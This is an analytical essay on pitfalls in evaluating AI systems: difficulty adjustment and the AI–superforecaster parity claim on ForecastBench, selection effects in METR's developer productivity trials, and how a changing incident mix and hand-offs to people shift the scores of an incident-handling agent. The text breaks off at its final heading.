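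The superforecasters, for example, had an average Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved questions, and the market's was 0.1003, so their margin was −0.0173. Adding the average market error C, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, gives an adjusted score of 0.0596, or 75.6 on the Brier Index. Their questions had been unusually hard for the market, and without the correction their index would have been about 71.

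When everyone answers the same questions, this correction subtracts the same amount from every score, so the ranking doesn't change. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, confirmed this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. The correction affects the ranking only when forecasters have answered different questions, and its assumptions are hardest to check in that case.

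The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus's summary of its technical report, the ranking by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Two other ways of correcting the scores reached 0.81 and 0.78. In some of the simulations, how hard a question was for the market was a poor guide to how hard it was for the forecasters. The results are good evidence that correcting the scores ranks forecasters more accurately than using raw scores. But a ranking with a correlation of 0.91 can still put forecasters of similar skill in the wrong order, and real questions may violate the model's assumptions in ways the simulations did not cover.

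### Waiting for answers

Questions about next week resolve before questions about next year, so a new model is at first scored only on short-term questions. ForecastBench adds a model to the tournament board 50 days after the model first takes part. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025, and the institute scheduled it to appear on 20 October. The wait makes the early score steadier, but the score still isn't representative of long-term forecasts, because a model's first dataset questions have by then resolved only for the 7-day and 30-day dates.

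Dominus reports that the institute's analysis found that market rankings had levelled off by then at a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, and that about 70% of the models in the top quarter early on stayed there.

A preliminary board shows results sooner, but only for dataset questions. In March 2026 it ranked four Google DeepMind models above the superforecasters, but by April, as more questions resolved, three of the models ranked below them (Good Judgment, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

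### What the parity finding rests on

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, gathers recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The equivalent figures were 15% and 16% for two entries from xAI and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

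The market data show no clear difference between Cassi and the superforecasters, but they are too imprecise to rule one out. In Dominus's figures, Cassi's margin over the market price was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi was ahead by 0.0047, with a margin of error of about 0.024. It could be 0.02 worse than the superforecasters, which is more than their entire advantage over the market, or almost 0.03 better.

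The results on dataset questions are stronger evidence for the AI systems. The institute had already found the systems level with the superforecasters on these questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above the human median on the preliminary board by July. The institute acknowledged the main weaknesses: it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

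### The objection to a frozen human baseline

A week later, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that continuously improving machines were being compared with forecasts people had made two years earlier. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment had also complained in April that they had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. An average of about eight people forecast each question, whereas even the company's smallest projects use at least 16, who can discuss the question and revise their forecasts. The company cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

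This objection limits the scope of the finding but doesn't show that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts is biased. Even if the correction for difficulty works perfectly, the institute has shown likely parity with the median of individual superforecasts made in July 2024, not with a team of superforecasters working as they normally do.

Good Judgment also points out that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and how they are worded. They can build special tools for each source, which the superforecasters had no chance to do. Murphy's agent, for instance, answers temperature questions with a statistical model of past years instead of the language model. The higher scores reflect better forecasts on ForecastBench, but the tools may not help with other kinds of question. A difficulty adjustment can't remove this advantage, because the questions are no easier for anyone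 who hasn't prepared.

A model can also score well by copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. A score earned by copying isn't wrong, but it is weak evidence of the model's own ability to forecast.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted every displayed price unchanged would have had a market index of 70.9 in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it, so most of their success came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi scored 76.6. Copying the displayed prices therefore can't explain Cassi's result, although Cassi could have found newer or better market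 prices by searching. Submitting the prices from the due date would have scored 72.3.

After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters each did significantly better than the market price on an ordinary test, which doesn't correct for the other 525. Dominus considers this test fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is weak for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high rank on much the same data.

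Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much adding a forecast to the price improves predictions. Adding forecasts from general-purpose models raised the probability given to the actual outcomes by only about 0.1% on average, with no improvement from 2024 to 2026. For the superforecasters the gain was about 9%, though this figure comes from 23 people and a single round. Specialised systems that search for information did slightly better than general models, but not reliably. The parity finding therefore applies to a few specially built systems, not to language models in general.

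### A score that fell without a new forecast

Between 9 April and 10 August 2026, the superforecasters' published market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though they made no new forecasts and their margin over the market barely changed. Dominus traced the fall to C, the average market error, which rose by 37% as more questions resolved. The benchmark adds C back to everyone's margin before converting it to the index.

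| | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' margin over the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average market error, C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the market price itself | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The drift makes it misleading to compare indices published on different dates. It also changes relative error. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported that the best AI system's Brier score on market questions was about 50% higher than the superforecasters', at 0.059 against 0.039. With August's value of C and the same margins, the scores would have been 0.079 and 0.060, or 33% higher. The margin over the market is safer to quote across dates because it does not depend on C.

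The parity finding came from a new AI entry with a better record, not from the drift. On any one date, C is the same for every forecaster, so it can't change their order on market questions. The best AI system in April was an older Cassi entry, whose index of 75.8 put it about 0.002 behind the market price. The Cassi entry that took the lead in the summer was 0.022 ahead of the market price, and it would have overtaken the superforecasters on April's scale too.

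The scale also changes within ForecastBench's leaderboard file, which contains Brier scores until 4 March 2026 and Brier Indices after that, under the same column names. Every forecaster's number jumps about a thousandfold at the change, and higher numbers become better instead of worse.

### When difficulty is not a constant

Subtracting the market's error is fair if a question that is harder for the market is harder for every forecaster by the same amount. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved forecasts. When the market's error rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's Brier score rose by only 0.067. Forecasters therefore did better relative to the market on harder questions.

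Caution alone can produce this pattern. Suppose the market price implies a 5% chance of an event, which is correct, and a cautious forecaster says 20%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than the market's by (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225. If the market price is 50%, the forecaster also says 50% and gets the same score as the market. Two copies of this forecaster would get different adjusted scores if one answered mostly near-certain questions and the other mostly toss-ups. This mix matters on ForecastBench because about half of its market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%.

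Dominus then grouped the questions by how far the market price was from 50%. The average forecaster's margin over the market varied by 0.035 between the extreme groups, about twice the superforecasters' advantage. Among the 90 forecasters who at least roughly matched the market, the margin varied by only 0.013. Reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full collection moved their margin from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The assumption is false in general, but correcting this particular violation hardly changes the human score.

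The reweighting balances only the questions' prices, not how long they took to resolve. The superforecasters' questions had two years, while the leading Cassi entry dates from May 2026, so its resolved questions had about three months. If Cassi's advantage over the market is larger on short-term questions, its index will probably fall as the longer ones resolve. If the advantage doesn't depend on the time horizon, the comparison is fair in this respect.

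### Comparing forecasters on identical questions

None of these corrections is necessary when two forecasters answer the same questions and the evaluator compares them question by question. Sharing questions also makes the average difference between them more precise. If both forecasters' scores have standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the standard error over n shared questions is

σ √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

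If two forecasters answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on the difference between their average scores is about 68% narrower than if they answer separate questions, where the correlation is zero. A tenth as many questions therefore gives the same precision.

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, uses this method to test changes to its system. Its benchmark, described in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), contains 1,907 questions that have already resolved. The agent works from a simulated date before the answer existed, and its search tool returns only saved web pages from before that date. Each version of the agent answers the same questions from the same pages. FutureSearch then bootstraps a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the questions and recalculating the average difference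 between two versions.

On 1,810 shared questions, FutureSearch's main system beat the best single-model agent in the comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003. The estimate for Cassi and the superforecasters was much less precise, with a margin of error of 0.024. The difference between agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 was 0.0005, which could easily be due to chance. Each full test costs around $2,000.

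Pairing changes a conclusion in Murphy's results. On first-round questions alone, Murphy's agent led xAI's Grok 4.20 by 1.4 points, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.51). The gap between their reported indexes was larger, at 2.8 points (73.3 to 70.5), because the agent's index also included a second round that was easier for it, while Grok's covered only the first.

Resampling can overstate precision if it treats related questions as independent. Murphy's 200 dataset questions produced 591 results because many resolved on several dates. All the questions from one dataset concern temperatures at French weather stations, whose readings have an average correlation of 0.93, so one warm day can resolve many of these questions the same way. Murphy resampled individual results in the comparisons with Grok and other outside systems, and notes that this ignores the dependence between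 dates.

Scoring forecasters on the same questions also doesn't mean the result will apply to other questions. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two different harnesses on the same questions. The harnesses performed equally well on events 30 days ahead, but at 60 days one had a Brier score of 0.154 and the other about 0.144. A test with only short-term questions would have missed the difference. This is also a reason to be careful with Cassi's three months of results.

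When past questions are replayed, a model may have learned the outcome in training, or a saved page may have been updated after its stated date. Murphy used similar safeguards and still found information from after the cutoff in about 1.5% of the search results that the agent kept. A team that tests many changes on one set of questions may also build a system that works only on those questions, so FutureSearch relies on live tournaments for its final check. Replaying is of little use for scoring people, because they can't forget outcomes they already know.

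Every season, Metaculus pays for a comparison of people and AI systems on live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest one, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The top four individuals in the summer were all human. Both sides answered the same new questions, so the result supports near-parity without any adjustment for difficulty. However, the margin of error is large, and the result concerns Metaculus's questions and professionals, not ForecastBench's.

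The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people. If superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions in the new round, the institute can compare them directly. It could also test its correction for question difficulty. To do this, it would apply the correction to the superforecasters' scores on one half of the questions and the AI systems' scores on the other half, then check whether the estimated gap matches the one measured directly.

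## A repeated trial from which the most affected tasks disappeared

A forecasting benchmark can adjust for a question's difficulty because somebody has answered the question, but an evaluation can't adjust for a task that never enters it. When entry is voluntary, the participants decide which tasks are left out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem when it repeated a trial of whether AI tools speed up programmers. Its trials measured people working with AI, not agents working alone, but the same problem arises in any repeated evaluation with voluntary entry, for instance when employees choose which jobs to give an agent, or when an agent can hand hard cases to a person.

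### Assigning tasks by coin toss

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tools or none. When it wasn't, they could not use any generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own working times.

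The coin toss came after the developer had described the task, so hard tasks were equally likely to end up in either condition. Fixing the tasks in advance also avoids a weakness of studies that count lines of code or finished changes. Developers with AI may write longer code or split one job into several, which raises those counts even though no more work gets done.

With only 246 tasks, one condition can still get harder tasks by chance. The analysis therefore adjusts for the developers' predictions:

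log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining error. The estimated change in task time is e^β − 1. In the first trial, tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed. A simple ratio of the average times gave 34% longer, partly because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts.

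The developers had expected AI to cut their times by 24%. Afterwards they still believed that it had cut them by 20%.

### Two results that cannot be subtracted

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks for $50 an hour. By then many programmers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the new data were unreliable for estimating how much AI now helps. The table gives the results from METR (2026), with negative numbers for time saved.

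| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimated effect of AI on task time went from +19% to −18% in half a year. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If the two estimates are independent, the ratio of task times with and without AI fell by 31%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 50%. But this interval doesn't account for changes in who took part and which tasks they submitted, so the 37-point difference may not measure how much AI's effect improved.

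The early figure covers all 16 developers, while the later one covers only the ten who came back. If AI had slowed the other six the most, their departure alone would make AI look more helpful. METR has published both datasets, so an analyst could recalculate the early effect for the same ten people. Their tasks would still differ between the two periods, because developers don't repeat tasks they have finished.

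The new developers are even harder to compare with the original group. Some of their projects were smaller and less mature, and Becker and colleagues had thought AI might help more on such projects, but the new developers' estimated saving was only 4%. The difference between their estimated saving and that of the returning developers could easily be due to chance.

### What the coin toss protects

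Randomisation makes the two conditions comparable when tasks are assigned, but it can't keep them comparable if something later affects one more than the other. It also can't make the submitted tasks representative of a developer's work.

| What happens | Is the comparison between conditions still fair? | Do the results still represent all the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers stay away | Yes | No |
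| Developers withhold some tasks | Yes | No |
| Lower pay changes who and what enters | Yes | No |
| Developers abandon more tasks in one condition | No | No |
| Developers can't time work with several agents | No | No |

The first losses came during recruitment. After the early trial, one developer said they were unlikely to take part again because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. A larger share of developers raised this objection for the second trial. Those who joined still had their tasks assigned fairly, but the group was missing some of the developers who expected the most from AI.

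Developers who did enter could still withhold tasks, and 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had withheld some because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Submitting such a task means a 50% chance of 18 extra hours of work, or nine extra hours on average. For a task that takes one hour with AI and two without, the average is only half an hour. The tasks on which developers expect AI to save the most hours are therefore the most likely to be withheld.

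Lower pay probably increased both kinds of selection, because $50 an hour is less compensation than $150 for the risk of having to work without AI. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut contributed. Expectations and pay both changed between the two trials, so the data can't show how much each contributed.

METR infers that its late-2025 estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. This inference assumes that the developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because developers were wrong even about whether AI saved them time overall. But people who overestimate every saving may still know which tasks would benefit most.

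### Unfinished tasks and unreliable times

Attrition, the loss of tasks or participants after assignment, is more damaging because it can make the comparison itself unfair. In the second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI. One finished none of these tasks, so there was no way to compare that developer's times with and without AI.

Suppose each condition has 100 tasks. Eighty take one hour with or without AI, and the other 20 take six hours without AI and three with it. The average time is 2 hours without AI and 1.4 hours with it, a saving of 30%. If developers working without AI abandon half of the long tasks, the average for their remaining tasks falls to 1.56 hours, and the apparent saving shrinks to 10%. Adjusting for forecast times would correct much of this error if the developers had predicted which tasks would be long, but less of it if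 the tasks they abandoned had turned out harder than they expected.

The early trial had less of this problem. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. Among developers who finished all their tasks, AI still increased task time by 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed these and found no sign that developers dropped them because of the assigned condition.

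Timing also became less reliable. In the first trial, the developers' reported times gave a slowdown of 24%, and screen recordings of the same tasks gave 25%. By the second trial, many developers were running agents on several tasks at once, a complication that METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions. If a developer starts an agent on one task, works on another for an hour, and then spends ten minutes checking the agent's code, the first task takes ten minutes of attention but 70 minutes by the clock. Reporting the longer time makes AI look slower, and the coin toss can't prevent this because the problem occurs mainly when AI is allowed.

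Even accurate times may not measure the value of the work. Some developers told METR that the quality of the finished code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed between the conditions. Others said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted. METR's *Investigación*, the Spanish version of its research list, describes a May 2026 article that separates AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of work. Suppose a small program would take ten hours to write without AI and one hour with it, but is worth only two hours of the developer's time. The developer would write it only with AI. The work would then go ten times as fast, but the hour spent would produce only two hours' worth of value.

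### Do predicted savings identify the right tasks?

An independent reanalysis partly tests whether developers know where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) combined all the published data from the second trial and estimated an overall time saving of 6%. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

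This pattern supports METR's view that the withheld tasks would have shown larger savings, but the evidence is weak. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and chose a cut-off that gave a larger difference. The analysis also reports no margins of error, so the 7-point gap may be due to chance.

To see how developers varied, TFD fitted a model with a separate AI effect for each developer. The largest estimated saving for any developer was 25%. Developers averaged only about 14 tasks each, so the individual estimates are noisy. Models of this kind reduce the noise by pulling each estimate towards the group average, so the true differences between developers may be larger than the estimates suggest. These figures don't measure the effect for people who never entered the trial.

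### How much could the missing tasks matter?

If q is the share of tasks that developers withheld, the saving over all their tasks is

overall saving = (1 − q) × saving on submitted tasks + q × saving on withheld tasks

Suppose that developers withheld 30% of their tasks and that AI would have halved the time each of these took. The average saving across all tasks would then be 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50% = 17.8%, compared with the 4% observed among new developers. This calculation assumes that submitted and withheld tasks would take equally long on average without AI.

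The 30% here is an assumption. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, so a developer who withheld one task in 50 counts the same as one who withheld half. METR also did not measure the savings on withheld tasks. The table shows how the overall saving depends on both assumptions. Negative numbers mean that AI makes the work slower.

| Share of tasks withheld | AI makes withheld tasks 19% longer | AI has no effect on them | AI halves their time |
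|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| 30% | −2.9% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| 50% | −7.5% | 2.0% | 27.0% |

The first column of results uses the slowdown from the early trial. That slowdown is probably too pessimistic for late 2025, but the new trial's data can't rule it out for tasks that nobody submitted. With 30% of tasks withheld, the overall saving can't exceed 33%, even if AI reduces the time for the withheld tasks to zero. The overall slowdown has no such limit, because a task can take any amount of extra time.

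Longer tasks also count for more, so if the withheld tasks would take twice as long as the submitted ones without AI, the estimated saving rises from 18% to 25%. METR's regression averages changes in the logarithm of task time, and on that scale the original assumptions give a saving of 21%. Even with all the assumptions fixed, the confidence interval for the observed 4% saving would put the 18% estimate anywhere from about 9% to 26%.

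TFD made a similar rough calculation, assuming that half of the tasks or developers were missing. It averaged the overall effect with the largest effect for any developer and included an extra gain for the tasks with large predicted savings, which gave about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favour large savings and doesn't present 20% as a best guess, so its closeness to 18% is not independent confirmation.

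A better estimate would start with a list of all the tasks, including the withheld ones. Developers already forecast how long each submitted task would take with and without AI. If they did the same for withheld tasks, METR would know q and could compare the predicted savings in the two groups. Where submitted and withheld tasks had similar forecasts, METR could give the submitted ones more weight to represent the withheld ones. If a withheld 20-hour task had no submitted equivalent, METR would still have to assume how much time AI saves on it.

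### Redesigning the trial

METR's proposed changes include higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials, which would give developers more reason to submit every task and finish it. This should reduce all the losses without changing what the trial measures, but the developers who most object to working without AI may still refuse. A short trial may also leave out long projects.

Another proposal is to assign AI by developer instead of by task, so that each person either uses it for everything or does without it. Developers allowed to use AI throughout have no reason to withhold tasks to avoid doing them without it. But METR expects fewer developers to join a trial that might bar them from using AI throughout, and those who do join may leave when they learn their assignment.

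Assigning developers rather than tasks to conditions also makes the estimate less precise, because the same person no longer works in both conditions. If each of 57 developers does 14 tasks and results from the same developer have a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs about 2.3 times as many tasks for the same precision. The correlation may be smaller in practice. In the early trial, Becker and colleagues found that differences between developers explained little of the variation in task times after adjusting for the forecasts.

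Giving everyone the same task prevents developers from withholding tasks, but the researchers then choose the task. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier study that asked programmers to write a basic web server and found they were 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues note that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the models' training data. A clear result on a fixed task can therefore be little evidence of how AI affects a developer's usual work.

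METR later piloted this approach in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

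The pilot avoids several problems of the earlier trials. Nobody has to work without AI, so it doesn't lose participants who would refuse to. Everyone works on the same task for the same length of time, and counting only active human time makes waiting for an agent less of a problem. But the pilot measures the advantage of one model over another, not the effect of AI compared with no AI, and it covers only one optimisation task. METR could connect successive models through a chain of such trials, as ForecastBench connects forecasters, but each link would add error, and measuring the full effect would still require a trial without AI.

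METR has also tried methods that don't restrict anyone's use of AI. METR (2026) analyzed staff members' sessions with Claude Code and estimated that seven people completed their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The selection bias is the opposite of the trial's, because the sample contains only tasks for which people had chosen to use AI. METR therefore treats the result as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. This upper bound and the trial's lower bound can't be combined into a range for one true value, because the two studies cover different people and work.

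Questionnaires can include people who would refuse a trial, but they depend on participants' judgment of what they would have achieved without AI. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that people had overestimated such gains before. The first trial had found a slowdown around March 2025, although it involved different people and measured working time rather than value.

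By mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the original trial. A repeat could keep the developers' own tasks but assign fewer of them to be done without AI, a change that METR's proposals don't include. If only 10% of tasks had to be done without AI, a developer who submitted the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without would spend an average of 1.8 extra hours on it instead of nine. The comparison would still be fair, but with so few tasks in one condition, the trial would need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision.

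## An incident-handling agent and a changing mix of incidents

The developers in METR's trial could hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. An agent that diagnoses faults in a company's computer systems is given whatever faults occur, but the mix still varies over time, and the agent's own work can change it.

Lenovo ran an incident-handling agent called OpsAgent for 53 days. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *OpsAgent* that the agent handled 10,492 incidents, such as full disks and configuration errors, and correctly diagnosed 84.09% of them. The agent also learns from the incidents it handles, so if its score rose from one month to the next, the cause could be learning, a larger share of easy incidents, or both.

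### How OpsAgent diagnoses and learns

When an incident occurs, OpsAgent collects performance measurements, logs and records of calls between services, then turns the unusual parts into text. Three agents read this text. One estimates when the fault began, another names the type of failure, and the last identifies the faulty component. They criticise one another's answers, revise their own and send engineers a joint report. All three run on a fairly small language model with 14 billion parameters.

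An engineer then tries to repair the fault the report describes. If the repair works, the diagnosis counts as correct. If it fails, OpsAgent receives that result and analyses the incident again.

The agents learn from confirmed cases in two ways. First, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, with a reward based on whether the diagnosis was correct and how a larger model scored the reasoning. Second, each agent keeps a memory of notes, adding one after each correct diagnosis that pairs the symptoms with what it learned. When a new incident arrives, the agent looks up notes with similar symptoms. A newer note replaces an older one that contradicts it. Because only correct diagnoses produce notes, the memory grows fastest for faults that the agent can already diagnose.

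Luo and colleagues tested this learning on OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 incidents from three real systems. They randomly put 60% of the incidents in a training set and tested OpsAgent on the rest. The percentages they report fit a test set of 133 incidents. Without any learning, OpsAgent got everything right on 11 of them (8.3%). It scored 12.0% after learning from 20% of the benchmark, 14.3% after 40%, and 16.5%, or 22 incidents, after 60%. With the full training set, the memory alone gave 17 correct diagnoses and reinforcement learning alone gave 14.

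Every version ran on the same test incidents, so an easier mix can't explain the gain. But the test set is small. If the results of the first and last versions were unrelated, the 8.3-point gain would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The margin is probably narrower, because the two versions are likely to succeed on many of the same incidents.

### How far the mix moves the score

About 70% of Lenovo's incidents were routine, and OpsAgent diagnosed 97% of these correctly in an average of 30 seconds. The rest were complex, involving several components, ambiguous symptoms or incomplete evidence, and OpsAgent diagnosed only 54% of them correctly. Its overall score was therefore 0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 54% = 84.1%.

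If the success rates stay the same and the routine share is w, the score is 54% plus 43w percentage points. It is 75.5% when half of the incidents are routine and 90.6% when 85% are. Every 10-point rise in the routine share adds 4.3 points, so a rise in that share from about 60% to 79% could raise the score from 80% to 88% without the agent learning anything.

Suppose agent A has OpsAgent's success rates, and agent B is worse on both types, succeeding on 94% of routine incidents and 48% of complex ones. A works in a month when half of the incidents are routine, and B works in a month when 85% are.

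| Agent | Routine incidents | Complex incidents | Routine share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 54% | 50% | 75.5% |
| B | 94% | 48% | 85% | 87.1% |

B's score is almost 12 points higher, although a company would be better off with A for every type of incident. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Slides from a talk by Microsoft (2009) give a medical example that compares two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), but a lower rate overall (78% against 83%). These percentages imply that about three-quarters of treatment A's patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of treatment B's.

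### Standardising the scores

The evaluator can correct such a reversal by standardising the scores, which means applying both agents' success rates to one common mix. On Lenovo's 70% routine mix, A scores 84.1% and B scores 0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 48% = 80.2%. The size of A's lead depends on which mix the evaluator chooses.

| Routine share in the common mix | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
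| 50% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 4.5 points |
| 70% | 84.1% | 80.2% | 3.9 points |
| 85% | 90.6% | 87.1% | 3.5 points |

A leads on every mix because it is better on both types of incident. If B instead diagnosed 98% of routine incidents correctly, it would overtake A on any mix with more than about 86% routine incidents. In that case, the evaluator should use the mix the company expects or report the success rate for each type separately.

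Standardisation can't correct for differences between incidents that the types don't capture. Suppose A diagnoses 70% of the complex incidents that resemble earlier ones and 30% of those that don't. If 60% of complex incidents resemble earlier ones, its success rate on complex incidents is 54%. If that share rises to 80%, the success rate rises to 62%, and standardising by "routine" and "complex" wouldn't remove the increase.

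When the incidents are sorted also matters, because anyone who sorts them after the agent's diagnosis may be influenced by the result. A full disk that the agent missed can look like a complex incident in hindsight. Moving such failures out of the routine group raises the routine success rate even if the agent hasn't improved. Luo and colleagues describe the two types but give no rule for sorting incidents into them.

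The method also requires both agents to have handled every type of incident, which may not hold when new types appear. Luo and colleagues note that new types appear continually in production systems. Suppose one appears after A has retired and makes up 10% of the workload, and B diagnoses half of these incidents. On the other 90%, with Lenovo's mix, A leads by 3.9 points. Nobody knows how A would have done on the new type. If it had diagnosed none of these incidents, B would lead overall by 1.5 points, and if it had diagnosed all of them, A would lead by 8.5. The evaluator can report this range, or compare the agents only on the types both have handled and state how much of the workload that leaves out.

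Standardised scores are less precise when there are few complex incidents. With 200 incidents in B's easy month, only 30 are complex. Standardising B's results to a 50% routine mix gives those 30 incidents half the weight, which roughly doubles the margin of error, from 4.6 points for the raw score to 9.1. If A also has 200 incidents, its standardised lead of 4.5 points has a margin of error of more than 10 points. Standardisation has corrected the misleading ranking, but there are too few data to show which agent is better.

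### Agents that change their own workload

So far the mix has changed for reasons unrelated to the agent, but an agent in regular use can also change which incidents count toward its score. The table starts with 100 incidents, using Lenovo's mix and OpsAgent's success rates, and shows the effect of one change at a time.

| Change | Routine | Complex | Correct diagnoses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
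| None | 70 | 30 | 84.1 | 84.1% |
| The agent hands half of the complex incidents to people | 70 | 15 | 76.0 | 89.4% |
| Engineers remove the causes of half of the routine incidents | 35 | 30 | 50.2 | 77.2% |
| The agent remembers ten of the complex incidents from before | 70 | 30 | 88.4 | 88.4% |

Handing incidents to people raises the score by 5 points, although the agent makes eight fewer correct diagnoses. This can still be good behaviour, especially if the agent hands over the incidents it would have got wrong. The evaluator should report the share of incidents handed over next to the accuracy on the rest.

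That share can change as people come to trust an agent. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system that handles network faults by following written procedures called playbooks. According to the paper, incidents move from human supervision to fully autonomous handling as their playbooks mature, which leaves engineers more time for novel failures. A score for autonomous incidents would therefore cover a different set of incidents each month, and a score for supervised incidents would increasingly cover unfamiliar faults.

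Removing the causes of routine incidents has the opposite effect on the score. In one case at Lenovo, OpsAgent traced failed orders to a full disk, and an engineer deleted old files and expanded the disk. If repairs like this halved the number of routine incidents, OpsAgent's score would fall by 7 points, even though the company would have 35 fewer incidents and OpsAgent would make about one fewer wrong diagnosis. This benefit would be visible in the number of incidents and the number left undiagnosed, but not in the percentage.

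An assistant can also attract more questions. *SiriusHelper* (2026), which describes an assistant for users of Tencent's data platform, tracks both the share of conversations that still lead to a support ticket and the total number of tickets. Suppose 40 of an assistant's 100 conversations lead to tickets, and its popularity then brings in another 100 conversations, all easy questions that don't. The share falls from 40% to 20%, but engineers still receive 40 tickets.

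Memory is the hardest case because it can move an incident from one type to another. In the last row of the table, ten of the 30 complex incidents repeat earlier ones, and the agent now diagnoses 97% of those ten. Its success rate on complex incidents rises from 54% to 68%. But engineers may start to call the ten familiar incidents routine, in which case the routine share appears to rise from 70% to 80% while the success rates remain 97% and 54%. Splitting the change in the score into shares and success rates would then attribute all 4.3 points to an easier mix, even though the gain came from the agent's learning. To avoid this, an evaluator should define the types by features that the agent's learning can't affect, such as the kind of alert and the number of components involved.

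### Has OpsAgent improved at Lenovo?

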